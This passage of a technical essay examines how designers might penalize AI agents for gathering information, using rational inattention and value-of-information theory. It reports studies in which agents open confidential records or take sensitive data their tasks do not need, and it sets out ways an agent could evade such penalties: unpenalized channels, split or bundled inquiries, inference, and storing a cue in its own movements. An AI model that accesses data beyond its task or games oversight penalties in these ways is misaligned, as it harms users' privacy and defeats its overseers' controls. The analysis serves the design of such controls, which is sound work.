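B is the largest reduction that any blind controller, one whose action doesn't depend on the state X, could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X; A) is the mutual information between X and the action A. Each bit the controller gathers can therefore improve on B by at most one bit. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* had already given the same inequality.

The proof treats a controller that can see as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which it chooses some particular action, a. On those occasions it does just what a blind controller that always chose a would do, starting from the distribution of X given a. It can't reduce the entropy of that distribution by more than B. Averaging over all its actions gives

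H(Y | A) ≥ H(X | A) − B

Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who does, so H(Y) is at least H(Y | A). Subtracting from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X | A) is the mutual information.

A controller that can either flip a bit or leave it alone can reach the limit. Without seeing the bit, it can't reduce the entropy, because flipping only swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1. If it sees the bit, it can flip every 1 and always end with 0, which removes one bit of entropy from a fair bit using one bit of information. A controller with a noisy sensor can fall short of the limit. If the bit starts as 1 with probability 0.3 and the sensor, like the consultant, is right 80% of the time, the controller gathers 0.236 bits of information but reduces the entropy by only 0.159 bits.

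### The guessing game

*Proof Explained*, a step-by-step account of the theorem, applies it to a game in which a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random. The player enters a string. If it matches the computer's string, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player does best by entering any string except 00000, say 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, because the computer might have picked either 00000 or 11111, and each of the other 30 possible outputs has probability 1/32. This gives an entropy of 4.94 bits, barely below the initial 5. A player who sees the first few bits can copy them and guess 1 for the rest:

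| Bits seen | Output entropy (bits) | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.938 | – |
| 1 | 4.851 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 4.637 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 4.108 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 2.829 | 1.280 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.829 |

B is 1 bit in this game. A blind player achieves it when the computer's string is either 00000 or 11111 with equal probability, because entering 11111 then always produces 00000. The theorem therefore limits a player who sees four bits to removing at most 5 bits of entropy. Such a player actually removes 2.17 bits. Someone who observed only this reduction could infer that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, though the player had four.

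The last bit seen removes 2.83 bits of entropy. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction but not how much the next bit can add. The last bit is worth much more here than the first few, so a player who already knew four bits would accept a far larger penalty to see the fifth than to see any of the others.

### Why the theorem and the counterexample are both right

The theorem measures benefit by how predictable the outcome is, while the counterexample uses Wentworth's measure, which counts how many different outcomes a system can bring about on demand. A sender who doesn't know the password can make the output predictable by sending all zeros. The output is then 0 whether or not the password is right, so its entropy is zero and knowing the password can't reduce it further. Knowing the password does let the sender choose what the output will be, and the million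 extra bits measure that choice.

The baseline B also matters, because it covers every possible starting distribution, including ones that the controller doesn't face. *Proof Explained* changes the game so that a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer's string is equally likely to be either of two. A blind player guesses right half the time, and the output has 3.48 bits of entropy. One bit of information tells the player which string it is and reduces the output's entropy to zero, a benefit of 3.48 bits over a blind player in the same position. The theorem still holds, because B is 0 in this game and the player who can see has reduced the initial entropy by only one bit.

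An agent compares a penalty with utility, and neither measure is utility. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for expected utility. Copying the inequality directly doesn't help. In the venture, a blind agent's best payoff over all starting distributions is 10, which it gets by entering when the state is certain to be good. No agent can get more than 10, however much it knows, so an inequality with that baseline would be true without any term for information. Comparing agents with the same prior gives the ordinary value of information, which grows with the stakes.

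### What a limit on the stakes guarantees

Information does limit benefit once the stakes have a limit. Tuisov proves that if an agent's loss is never more than L, then

value of information ≤ L × √(I / 2)

where I is the mutual information in nats. The idea is that a signal which barely moves the agent's probabilities can't move the expected loss of any act very far either. For the venture, the loss is the shortfall from the best act in the actual state, so L is 10. The consultant's report could be worth at most 2.86 by this formula, and it is actually worth 1.

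A limit of this kind can exist even if payoffs have no strict maximum. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) gives one for the value of perfect information when payoffs are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme payoffs are no more common than under a normal distribution.

Dividing Tuisov's formula by I shows that the break-even weight is at most L / √(2I). That settles the matter for any one signal whose information content the designer knows. But the limit rises as the information shrinks, and for an undecided agent the break-even weight rises with it. If the agent starts out thinking that the two states are equally likely, the venture gives these figures:

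| How often the consultant is right | Value of the report | Mutual information (nats) | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0.693 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.193 | 15.6 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.020 | 49.7 |
| 51% | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 500 |

At a prior of 0.3, the report that is right 60% of the time was worth nothing and needed no penalty. At 0.5, the agent is indifferent between its options, so even the slightest evidence can change its decision. The value of a weak report falls in proportion to its edge over guessing, but its information falls with the square of that edge, so halving the edge roughly doubles the penalty weight needed to stop the agent from taking the report. The designer can choose a large enough weight if the consultant's accuracy is fixed, but not if the agent can make its own signals as weak as it likes.

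## How large a penalty must be when the agent chooses what to learn

The break-even weights so far apply to an agent that can only accept or refuse a given signal. Many agents can choose among signals. If the penalty deters a robot vacuum from studying its owners' routines, it could still check whether the hall light is on. To keep such an agent ignorant, λ has to exceed the break-even weight of every signal the agent could choose, including ones the designer never thought of.

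### Rational inattention

Economists model this choice using rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed from 1998 onward. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply it to choices among a few options. A person in their model can pick any signal. After seeing its outcome, the person takes the act with the highest expected payoff. The model subtracts λ from the person's payoff for each unit of mutual information between the signal and the state, which is roughly like charging a fee for each yes-or-no question.

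Economists usually use λ to represent the effort of finding things out. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, estimates λ for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks, who must judge from a brief description whether a task suits them. At the estimated λ, a worker takes a task with an average probability of 2.62%. Wang calculates that this would rise to 8.90% if λ were halved and to 12.87% if it were zero. When learning about a task takes a lot of effort, these workers mostly stick to their default of skipping it.

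A penalized agent solves the same problem, except that the designer sets λ. The model may fit such an agent better than it fits people. Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, imagines someone who must judge whether most of 100 balls on a screen are red. The model predicts that they will do as well with 51 red balls as with 60, but experiments show that people find nearly even splits harder to judge. This is a flaw in a theory of human effort but not in a penalty, because the designer decides what to penalize.

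### What the agent learns at a weight of 6

Suppose λ is 6 and the agent faces the venture with a prior of 0.3. A perfect signal isn't worth the penalty. The agent would instead choose a signal with two outcomes, one that makes it enter and one that makes it stay out, because the best signal never needs more outcomes than there are acts. As Matějka and McKay point out, an agent that would do the same thing after two different outcomes gains nothing from the penalty it incurs to tell them apart.

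The payoffs and λ determine how far apart the two posteriors should be. *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) uses the rule that each state's probability after "enter", divided by its probability after "stay out", equals e raised to the power of that state's payoff difference over λ. This ratio is e^(10/6), or 5.29, for the good state and e^(−10/6), or 0.19, for the bad state. The only posteriors for the good state that satisfy both are 0.84 after "enter" and 0.16 after "stay out". They must average to the prior of 0.3, so the signal's outcome is "enter" about 21% of the time.

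| Signal | Value | Mutual information (nats) | Penalty at λ = 6 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal | 3 | 0.611 | 3.67 | −0.67 |
| Consultant who is right 80% of the time | 1 | 0.164 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Signal the agent would choose | 1.41 | 0.173 | 1.04 | 0.37 |

The agent's own signal carries only slightly more information than the consultant's report but is worth 41% more. With it, the agent approves 58% of good ventures and 5% of bad ones, compared with 80% and 20% using the consultant's report. The agent gives up some good ventures because a signal that usually confirms its expectations is penalized less.

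When the agent chooses to learn, its posteriors don't depend on its prior. At λ = 6, an agent with any prior between 0.16 and 0.84 chooses a signal that moves its belief to one of those two values, while an agent with a prior outside this range learns nothing. A larger λ narrows the range, to between 0.475 and 0.525 at λ = 100.

### The weight that stops all learning

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, give a test for whether shoppers would ever consider a new product. It also shows when a penalized agent will learn nothing and keep to its default act, the one it would choose without any signal. This happens when every other act a satisfies

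E[exp((U(a, s) − U(default, s)) / λ)] ≤ 1

where the expectation uses the prior.

To see where this comes from, write q for the overall probability that the agent enters the venture. Matějka and McKay show that the agent's best plan has the q that maximizes

λ × [0.3 × ln(1 − q + q × e^(10/λ)) + 0.7 × ln(1 − q + q × e^(−10/λ))]

and that the maximum is the agent's expected utility after the penalty. If the agent never enters, q is 0 and so is the whole expression. As q increases, the curve can bend only downward, so it rises above 0 only if it is already rising at q = 0. Its slope there is

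λ × [0.3 × e^(10/λ) + 0.7 × e^(−10/λ) − 1]

The agent therefore learns nothing if 0.3 × e^(10/λ) + 0.7 × e^(−10/λ) is at most 1, which is the test above with a payoff of 0 for the safe act. With x = e^(10/λ), this becomes 0.3x² − x + 0.7 ≤ 0, which is true when x is between 1 and 7/3. The smallest weight λ that stops all learning is 10 ÷ ln(7/3), or about 11.8.

For any prior p below 0.5, the same steps give a threshold of 10 ÷ ln((1 − p)/p):

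| Prior | Weight that stops a perfect signal | Weight that stops all learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 4.55 |
| 0.3 | 4.91 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.94 | 24.7 |
| 0.49 | 7.07 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 7.21 | No finite weight |

The threshold of 11.8 is well above the break-even weights of the consultants in the previous section, none of which exceeded 6.50 at this prior, because the signals that take the largest penalty to deter are rare tips. For example, a consultant might approve only one venture in a hundred, with each approval raising the agent's probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The tip is worth just 0.04 on average, but it carries only 0.0034 nats, so its break-even weight is 11.7. Making the tip rarer brings the break-even weight as close to 11.8 as one likes. An agent with a limited choice of signals might stop acquiring them at a lower weight, but no set of signals requires a higher one.

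The threshold grows in proportion to the stakes, as break-even weights do, so doubling the venture's payoffs raises it to 23.6.

### How other options change the threshold

The designer can apply the test to one act at a time. Caplin and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. A weight of about 24.8 stops all learning here, and would still do so with fifty such risky options.

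A new option can still make a previously sufficient penalty too small if it changes the default. At λ = 12, the agent facing the venture learns nothing and never enters. If it can also bet against the venture, gaining 10 in the bad state and losing 10 in the good one, that bet becomes the default, with an expected utility of 4. Switching from the bet to the venture changes the payoff by 20 in either state, so the threshold rises to 23.6, and at λ = 12 the agent starts learning again. It now enters the venture about 21% of the time, although the venture itself has not changed. Matějka and McKay prove more generally that adding an option can make a rationally inattentive agent choose an old one more often.

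The agent's choices can also be a poor guide to how much it is learning. In the example from Caplin and colleagues, the agent always takes the safe option when the penalty weight λ is 30, sometimes takes it at λ = 20, never takes it at λ = 2, and sometimes takes it again at λ = 1. At λ = 30 and λ = 20, it takes the safe option largely to avoid the penalty for learning about the others. At λ = 1, it takes the safe option after finding that all five risky options are probably bad.

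### Why a tie defeats the penalty

When an act is only slightly worse than the default, the threshold is roughly the average squared payoff difference divided by twice the expected shortfall. At a prior of 0.49, entering the venture has an expected utility of −0.2, so the threshold is about 100 ÷ (2 × 0.2) = 250. At a prior of 0.5, the shortfall is zero and no finite weight is enough.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, explain such differences by separating three situations that an agent can be in:

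- A confident agent has one best act, which stays best if its beliefs shift slightly, so small shifts are worth nothing to it.
- An undecided agent has two or more acts tied for best. Any signal that breaks the tie has value, roughly in proportion to how far it shifts the agent's beliefs.
- A flexible agent can adjust its act smoothly as its beliefs change. The value of a signal goes roughly with the square of the shift.

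De Lara and Gossner illustrate all three with a person buying insurance. If the person thinks a loss is unlikely, they buy none, and slightly worse news won't change that. At a loss probability of about 0.334, no insurance and a substantial amount are equally good for them. Above that, they always insure, and slightly worse news makes them buy slightly more. The old amount was already close to right, so the news is worth little to them.

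The mutual information in a weak signal also scales with the square of the shift in the agent's probability. A penalty on mutual information therefore scales in the same way as the value of information to a flexible agent, but not to an undecided one. To compare the three cases, suppose a flexible forecaster reports a probability for the good state and loses 10 times the square of its error. Each signal below is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's probability by the amount shown.

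| Agent | Value of a shift of 0.1 | Break-even weight | Value of a shift of 0.01 | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (venture, prior 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flexible (forecaster, prior 0.5) | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Undecided (venture, prior 0.5) | 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 500 |

A weight of 5 stops the forecaster from learning anything, whatever its prior. Any signal is worth 10 times the average squared shift it causes in the forecaster's probability. The mutual information is always at least twice that average, so the break-even weight can't exceed 5. A lower weight is enough to stop a confident agent from acquiring weak signals, although the rare tips show that such an agent may still accept the penalty for a small chance of a large shift.

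The undecided agent always learns something, but a large penalty weight limits how much. At λ = 100, an agent with a prior of 0.5 moves only to a posterior of 0.475 or 0.525, learning about 0.00125 nats out of a possible 0.693. Increasing the weight tenfold cuts the amount learned about a hundredfold. A designer who only needs the agent to stay highly uncertain can accept some learning at ties, though this is less reassuring if the agent faces many ties and can combine what it learns from each.

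### When the first scrap of information is worthless

A 1984 result by Radner and Stiglitz seems to offer the designer some help. As Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, it concerns signals whose quality can vary continuously from zero, where they are pure noise. If the probabilities of the signal's outcomes and the agent's best response both change smoothly with quality, the marginal value of information is zero at zero quality.

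The reason is that an agent with almost no information does almost the same thing whatever the signal shows. Slightly better information changes how likely each outcome of the signal is in each state, but that doesn't matter if the agent does the same thing after every outcome. The agent's response also changes slightly, but the agent was already making the best choice, so a small adjustment gains almost nothing.

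Chade and Schlee note that a buyer of information who faces a fixed price per unit of quality will buy either a substantial amount or none. This would help a designer, since even a small penalty would deter small amounts of learning. But the result fails when two acts are tied for best, because the slightest evidence can then change the agent's best act. It also fails when a signal occasionally shifts beliefs a long way, even if it usually shows nothing. De Lara and Gossner find the same for an agent that watches briefly for a rare event. Even a confident agent can value the first moment of watching if seeing the event would change its decision.

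An agent that chooses its own signals can look for these exceptions. Whitmeyer proves that if the agent gets the best signal for each amount of information, and the measure is mutual information or something like it, the first small amount of information always has positive value and further amounts are never worth more per unit. For the venture at a prior of 0.3, the first small amount is worth 11.8 per nat, so that is the threshold for the penalty weight. A designer who had observed only that slightly accurate consultants were worthless might have set the weight far too low.

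De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value to every agent. The condition depends only on how far the signals shift beliefs, not on the agent's preferences. This suggests basing a penalty on the size of that shift instead of on mutual information.

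### Changing the shape of the penalty

Mutual information fails as a penalty at ties because it is so small for small changes of belief. It is the average relative entropy between the posterior and the prior, which is zero when beliefs don't move and almost flat near that point. The value function has a sharp corner at a tie, so the penalty needs a corner too in order to outweigh the value of a small shift in belief.

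If the penalty is proportional to the expected shift in the agent's probabilities, some finite rate is high enough to offset the value of anything the agent could learn. For two states, the shift is the change in the probability of the good state. With more, it is the total probability that moves from some states to others. De Lara and Gossner prove that the value of information never exceeds a constant times the expected shift, where the constant depends on the agent's whole set of options.

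The payoff range, meaning the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs the agent could get, is always a large enough constant. Suppose that some outcome of a signal would lead the agent to choose act a. The agent could also choose a without the signal, so its gain from that outcome is at most the amount by which the outcome raises the expected utility of a. Moving a given amount of probability between states can't raise the expected utility by more than that amount times the payoff range. Averaging over the outcomes gives

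value of information ≤ payoff range × expected shift

If the penalty is the expected shift times a coefficient at least as large as the payoff range, no signal can be worth more than its penalty, whatever the prior.

The venture's payoffs run from −10 to 10, so a coefficient of 20 is always enough to stop all learning. A coefficient of 10 is enough if the agent can only enter or stay out. If the agent can also bet against the venture, 20 is needed, because at a prior of 0.5 a perfect signal is then worth 10 and shifts the agent's probability by 0.5. The required coefficient depends much less on the prior than an entropy-based weight does. For the original venture, it is 7.1 at a prior of 0.3, 9.8 at 0.49 and 10 at 0.5.

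Setting a proportional penalty slightly too low lets the agent learn much more than the same error with a mutual-information penalty. At a prior of 0.3, a perfect signal shifts the agent's probability by 0.42 on average. If the proportional penalty's coefficient is 10% below its threshold of 7.1, the agent does best by choosing the perfect signal and learning everything. If the weight on mutual information is 10% below its threshold of 11.8, the agent learns only 0.017 nats, about 3% of what a perfect signal carries. Csaba observes that an agent penalized for mutual information never becomes certain of anything that affects its payoffs, and that this isn't true of every penalty. The mutual-information penalty per unit of change in belief becomes very high as the agent nears certainty, while the proportional penalty's does not.

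Another way to penalize small shifts more heavily is to use Tuisov's limit from the previous section, L × √(I / 2), as the penalty. If L is at least the agent's largest possible loss, the agent has nothing to gain from learning, even at a tie. But each additional nat adds less to the penalty than the one before, so if L is too low, the agent has a reason to learn a lot at once. Splitting one inquiry into several could also change the total under either of these penalties.

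Sims's 2003 model instead sets a fixed limit on how much information a person can process. Matějka and McKay describe this as a cost that is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. A designer who could enforce such a limit on an agent wouldn't need to know its payoffs. But the agent would use its allowance to learn whatever was most valuable to it, which might be what the designer wanted to keep from it.

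### Knowing the payoff range

To rule out all learning with a proportional penalty, the designer needs to know the payoff range but not the agent's prior or the signals available to it. This makes the penalty much easier to set, especially since the agent's prior may be hard to observe. But the range has to cover everything the agent could use the knowledge for. If one fact bears on a hundred ventures and the agent is penalized only once for learning it, the range is 2,000 instead of 20.

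The designer may be able to limit the range. If the agent's total task score always lies between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 1 is enough, however many decisions the knowledge would improve. This works only if the agent values the score itself. A system that has come to value something else, like Salib's machine that values bending metal, may have a much wider range.

A coefficient as large as the payoff range also turns the penalty into a ban. The system designing a transit network could never learn about its passengers, however much that would improve the network. To allow the most useful learning, the system's designer would have to lower the coefficient and work out what each piece of knowledge was worth. A proportional penalty that let the system learn a little about its passengers might then let it learn everything about them.

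## Penalizing the actions that gather information

An action penalty lowers the agent's score each time it does something the designer has classed as inquiry, such as opening a file, running a test or querying a database. The penalty can be a flat amount per act or grow with how much the act is likely to reveal. A flat penalty is easy to apply because the designer needs only a log of the agent's actions. But the agent loses nothing for what it learns in other ways, so it has no reason to refuse or forget that information.

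### How an agent plans under the penalty

An agent that plans ahead compares the penalty for an inquiry with the value of everything the inquiry makes possible, including further inquiries. Suppose the agent facing the venture can order reports from several consultants, each right 80% of the time and independent in their mistakes, at a penalty of 1.1 per report. One report is worth only 1, so an agent that considered reports singly would order none. But after a favourable report, a second one is worth 1.68, because it either raises the agent's probability to 0.87 or returns it to 0.3 and keeps the agent out. The plan of ordering one report, then a second only if the first is favourable, is worth 1.64 and has an expected penalty of 1.1 × 1.38 = 1.52, so the agent orders the first report. A penalty above about 1.19 would prevent this.

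Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, work out plans like this for language models that lose some of their reward by exploring. In their simplest task, one of several boxes holds a prize, and each box the agent checks before choosing multiplies its reward by γ (gamma), a number below 1. The agent's best plan is to keep checking the most likely box until it assigns some box a probability above γ, and then choose that box. In another task, the agent can look up the answer to a question or answer from memory. If γ is 0.8 and a lookup would make it right 90% of the time, looking up the answer earns 72% of the full reward on average, so an agent that is 75% sure of its own answer should answer from memory. This penalty is a fraction of the reward, so increasing the reward doesn't weaken its effect as it would weaken the effect of a fixed λ.

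An agent can follow such rules only if it can gauge its own knowledge. On a set of factual questions, the stated confidence of Ding and colleagues' model differed from its accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. A correction based on other questions cut the gap to about 3 points. Without that correction, a penalty might stop the model from looking up answers it doesn't have.

### Channels without a penalty

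Good's theorem still applies to every source of information the designer does not penalize. Suppose a perfect signal about the venture is worth 3 to the agent and carries a penalty of 4, which is enough to deter it. The agent must also choose between two jobs: filing, which pays 4, and auditing the venture's accounts, which pays 2 and also reveals the state. The designer has classed auditing as work, so it carries no penalty. The agent chooses the audit because the pay and the information are together worth 5, and nothing in the log looks like an attempt to learn about the venture.

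In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when one source of information becomes unavailable. In each of 55 tasks, an agent needed one personal fact, such as the terminal where the user's flight would arrive. It could ask the user, consult a public page or open a confidential record, and all three would give the same answer. Across five open-weight models, agents opened the confidential record in 30% of successful runs, and in 45% when the user was unavailable. The rate for the most cautious model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 10% to 42%, because it had avoided the record largely by asking the user.

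The researchers changed which sources were available rather than penalizing their use, but a penalty on one source could also redirect an agent to another. Redirecting the agent may be enough to protect privacy, since a public page exposes less than a travel account, but the agent still learns the terminal from any of the three sources.

A free channel can also make an agent more willing to accept the penalty on another. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* points out that the promise of free information later can lead someone to acquire more information at a cost now. Take the consultants who are right 60% and 70% of the time. At a prior of 0.3, either report is worth nothing alone, but if both are favourable, the agent's probability rises to 0.6 and it enters the venture. An agent that expects the more accurate report for free would therefore accept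 a penalty of up to 0.42 for the less accurate one.

### Acts that inform and also do the job

In one of Ding and colleagues' tasks, an agent must write code that loads a data file in an unknown format. The agent can run a test that reveals one detail of the format, or it can run its code. Running the code may produce the answer, and if it fails, the error messages help reveal the format. Penalizing only tests would therefore encourage the agent to use its code as a test, but penalizing code runs would penalize the agent for doing the task.

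The robot vacuum has the same problem. Suppose cleaning under a desk adds 20 square metres of clean floor, but the crumbs there reveal one unit of knowledge about the owners. If the penalty of 50 applies to cleaning there, the vacuum leaves the floor dirty. If the designer exempts cleaning, the vacuum learns from the crumbs.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *CARE-PO* while training agents to save money by making fewer tool calls, such as web searches and file reads. They examined 221 attempts at a benchmark of long research tasks and judged that the agents could have dropped or merged 68% of their calls without losing evidence the answer needed. But when they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional reward for efficiency, it drifted toward making no calls at all.

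Their own method sets a budget of calls for each training task in advance and multiplies the reward for success by a factor that falls as the agent uses more of the budget. It also penalizes missing evidence, so an attempt with no calls is penalized as much as one that uses the whole budget and finds everything. The method was tested with two settings on each of three model sizes. In five of the six cases, the trained model succeeded more often on the research benchmark than the untrained model and made fewer calls. On four other benchmarks, the middle-sized model made fewer calls but was somewhat less accurate.

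This suggests that a penalty can cut needless inquiry without ruining the task if the designer can list the evidence each task needs. Ye and colleagues had another model extract those lists from successful attempts. A designer who wants to keep the agent ignorant of certain things also needs a list of what it mustn't learn, and the two lists may overlap, as they would for the transit network.

### Deciding what a task needs

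The privacy law principle of data minimization requires an organization to collect, use and share only the personal data it needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two obstacles to applying it to AI agents. Someone has to work out what data a request in ordinary language requires, and the agent's access has to be limited before anyone knows exactly what it will need.

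*AgentDAM* (2025) tests whether web agents use private information only when their task requires it. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) study the earlier step of acquiring that information. They wrote 1,182 cases and decided in advance which items each task needed, counting an item as needed only if the agent could not complete the task without it. In one case, the agent needs two laboratory results. It can request those two fields or the whole patient record, which includes a national identity number and home address.

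All ten models tested, from 2024 and 2025, acquired sensitive information that the task didn't need, in 7% to 52% of cases. Models that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Completing the tasks didn't require this information, because every case could be completed within the limits.

Instructions helped only partly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a warning in the system prompt cut the rates by between a quarter and a little under half. In Biéchy and colleagues' tests, telling agents to prefer the least intrusive source barely changed their behaviour. Labelling each source by intrusiveness lowered the use of confidential records from 30% to 23%, and doing both lowered it to 15%. Both studies show that agents look at more information than they need even when nothing in the task rewards it. Neither trained agents with a penalty, so how well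 one would work remains untested in these studies.

A designer can also limit what reaches the agent. *Minim* (2026) scores each element of a web page from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for necessity to the task, and filters the page before the agent sees it. This covers information the agent would otherwise receive without looking for it, but it depends on the same judgement about what the task needs.

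### Splitting and bundling inquiries

If the penalty depends on how much each inquiry reveals, the total can depend on how the agent divides its inquiries. Suppose the penalty is 10 times the square of the information in nats. A perfect signal about the venture then incurs 10 × 0.611² = 3.73, so the agent refuses it. But it could learn the same thing in two steps. One signal moves its probability to either 0.09 or 0.91, which halves its entropy, and another reveals the state. The two steps carry equal amounts of information, and the total penalty falls to 1.87. The agent now gains 1.13. Dividing an inquiry that carries I nats into n equal parts changes a squared penalty from I² to

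n × (I/n)² = I²/n

which is 1/n of its original size.

| Number of equal parts | 10 × square of information | 6 × information | 10 × √(information / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.73 | 3.67 | 5.53 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 3.67 | 7.82 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 3.67 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 3.67 | 55.3 |

In *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, Bloedel and Zhong (2020) study this problem for an agent that can acquire a signal in any sequence of pieces. They distinguish the signal's direct cost, for acquiring it all at once, from its indirect cost, which is the lowest average total over all such sequences. One method they analyze reduces the total without careful design of the pieces. Suppose a database answers each request with probability 1/100, and the penalty is proportional to the square of the expected information. Each request carries a hundredth of the expected information of one that is always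 answered, so its penalty is a ten-thousandth as large. The agent needs a hundred requests on average, so the expected total is a hundredth of the original penalty. The agent can bring this total as close to zero as it likes by making answers even rarer.

A penalty proportional to the expected fall in entropy offers no such saving. If the agent's entropy starts at H₀, averages H₁ after one step and averages H₂ after another, the total penalty is

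λ × (H₀ − H₁) + λ × (H₁ − H₂) = λ × (H₀ − H₂)

The middle term cancels, so the total penalty depends only on where the agent's probabilities start and end. This is the chain rule for information. Bloedel and Zhong prove that a penalty has this property exactly when it is the expected change in some fixed convex function of the agent's probabilities.

The penalty in the table's last column, which is based on Tuisov's limit, grows when the agent splits an inquiry into equal parts. The penalty on the expected shift in probability also grows, because a perfect signal shifts the agent's probability by an expected 0.42 in one step but by a total of 0.48 in the two steps above. If either penalty is high enough to outweigh the value of every signal at every prior, splitting doesn't help, because the agent would gain nothing at any step.

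However, the designer can't calculate a fall in entropy from a log of actions alone, because it also depends on the agent's prior. The same consultant's report reduces entropy by an average of 0.164 nats for an agent with a prior of 0.3 and 0.193 nats for one with a prior of 0.5. Bloedel and Zhong show that, under fairly mild conditions, no penalty can both ignore the agent's beliefs and prevent the agent from lowering its penalty by acquiring information in stages. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The cost of information*, propose a measure under which the penalty for two independent signals is the sum of their separate penalties. An agent can still lower its average penalty by seeing the first signal before deciding whether it needs the second. If the penalty is 1.1 per report, ordering two reports together incurs 2.2. Ordering the second only after a favourable first one leads to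 the same decisions and incurs 1.52 on average.

A flat penalty per act has a different weakness because it encourages the agent to ask for everything at once. In the hospital case, requesting two laboratory results and requesting the entire patient record each count as one query. The agent therefore has no reason to make the narrow request, and some reason to make the broad one because it might need another field later.

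### Learning by thinking

An agent can also learn by reasoning about evidence it already has. The usual calculation of the value of information leaves out this kind of learning because it assumes that the agent has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports.

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) imagine a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth $1,000,000 to an agent that learns it. The combination has 40 binary digits. Knowing the first 20 reveals nothing about the secret number, so by the usual calculation those digits are worth nothing. But knowing them reduces the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. If the agent has time for about a million tries, its chance of opening the safe rises from about one in a million to certainty.

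Halpern and Pass account for this by having the agent choose a program instead of an act. The agent may be unsure how long each program will run and whether its answer will be right, even if both are mathematically determined. In one example, the agent gets 10 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, or 1 for passing. If it thinks both answers are equally likely and has no good test, learning of a fast and reliable program is worth close to 9. The value of this computational information is then a special case of the ordinary value of information.

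Penalizing acts of observation doesn't penalize this kind of learning. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark may contain an example. After each task, they removed the agent's tools and questioned it about a protected fact. On average, agents disclosed the fact in 13% of cases even though the log showed no acquisition outside the task's limits. The researchers don't establish how, but an agent could have inferred the fact from permitted data or guessed it.

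The designer could also penalize computation. Halpern and Pass allow an agent's utility to fall with its program's running time. This makes long chains of inference less attractive, but it doesn't stop short ones, and it makes hints more valuable. Suppose each try at the safe costs one cent. Searching all the combinations would cost billions of dollars, so an agent without a hint gives up. With the first 20 digits, it expects to spend about $5,200 and gain $1,000,000. The digits are therefore worth about $995,000 to it, though they carry no information about the secret number. To stop an agent that has them, the designer would have to charge about $1.91 per try.

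A penalty that high on each step of computing would also stop most useful thinking, because it applies regardless of what the agent is thinking about. A smaller penalty can still distort the agent's conclusions. Halpern and Pass consider an agent that is penalized for each piece of evidence it processes. Once the agent is confident enough, the expected benefit of another piece no longer exceeds the penalty, so it ignores everything that follows. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs could receive the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one stops processing evidence before it starts to favor the other conclusion.

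Penalizing only thoughts about a protected subject would leave other thinking unpenalized. But the designer would have to know what each computation was about, and they can't learn that by counting processor steps.

### Penalizing recall

Another possibility is to penalize the agent each time it retrieves something from memory. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, propose this for robots with limited computing power. Their example is a robot replacing a control board, which must look at how the cables attach before it unplugs them and recall the arrangement hundreds of steps later. At each decision, the robot should retrieve the set of memories that maximizes

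value of information − C × number of memories

where C is the cost of recalling one. The rule values memories as a set because two of them may be useful only together.

A penalty on each retrieval would help with the problem of reuse, because it applies at every decision that draws on a stored report. If the reports are kept in a separate memory store, the designer can count retrievals without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

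Strauss and colleagues haven't yet tested the pricing rule, but they have tested a retrieval system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent must remember a cue until a later choice. The system needed 0.59 million training steps to do well, compared with 0.94 million for a system that selected memories by absolute position.

An agent with no retrieval system also learned the task, in 1.38 million steps, although it could see only its last few observations. In some runs, it turned right and back every two steps after seeing one cue but not after seeing the other, then used its recent movements to work out which cue it had seen. A penalty on retrieval would not have applied to this way of remembering the cue.

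## Penalizing what the agent believes

A belief penalty depends on what the agent knows at a given moment, however it came to know it. An agent under such a penalty maximizes

V(p) − λ × K(p)

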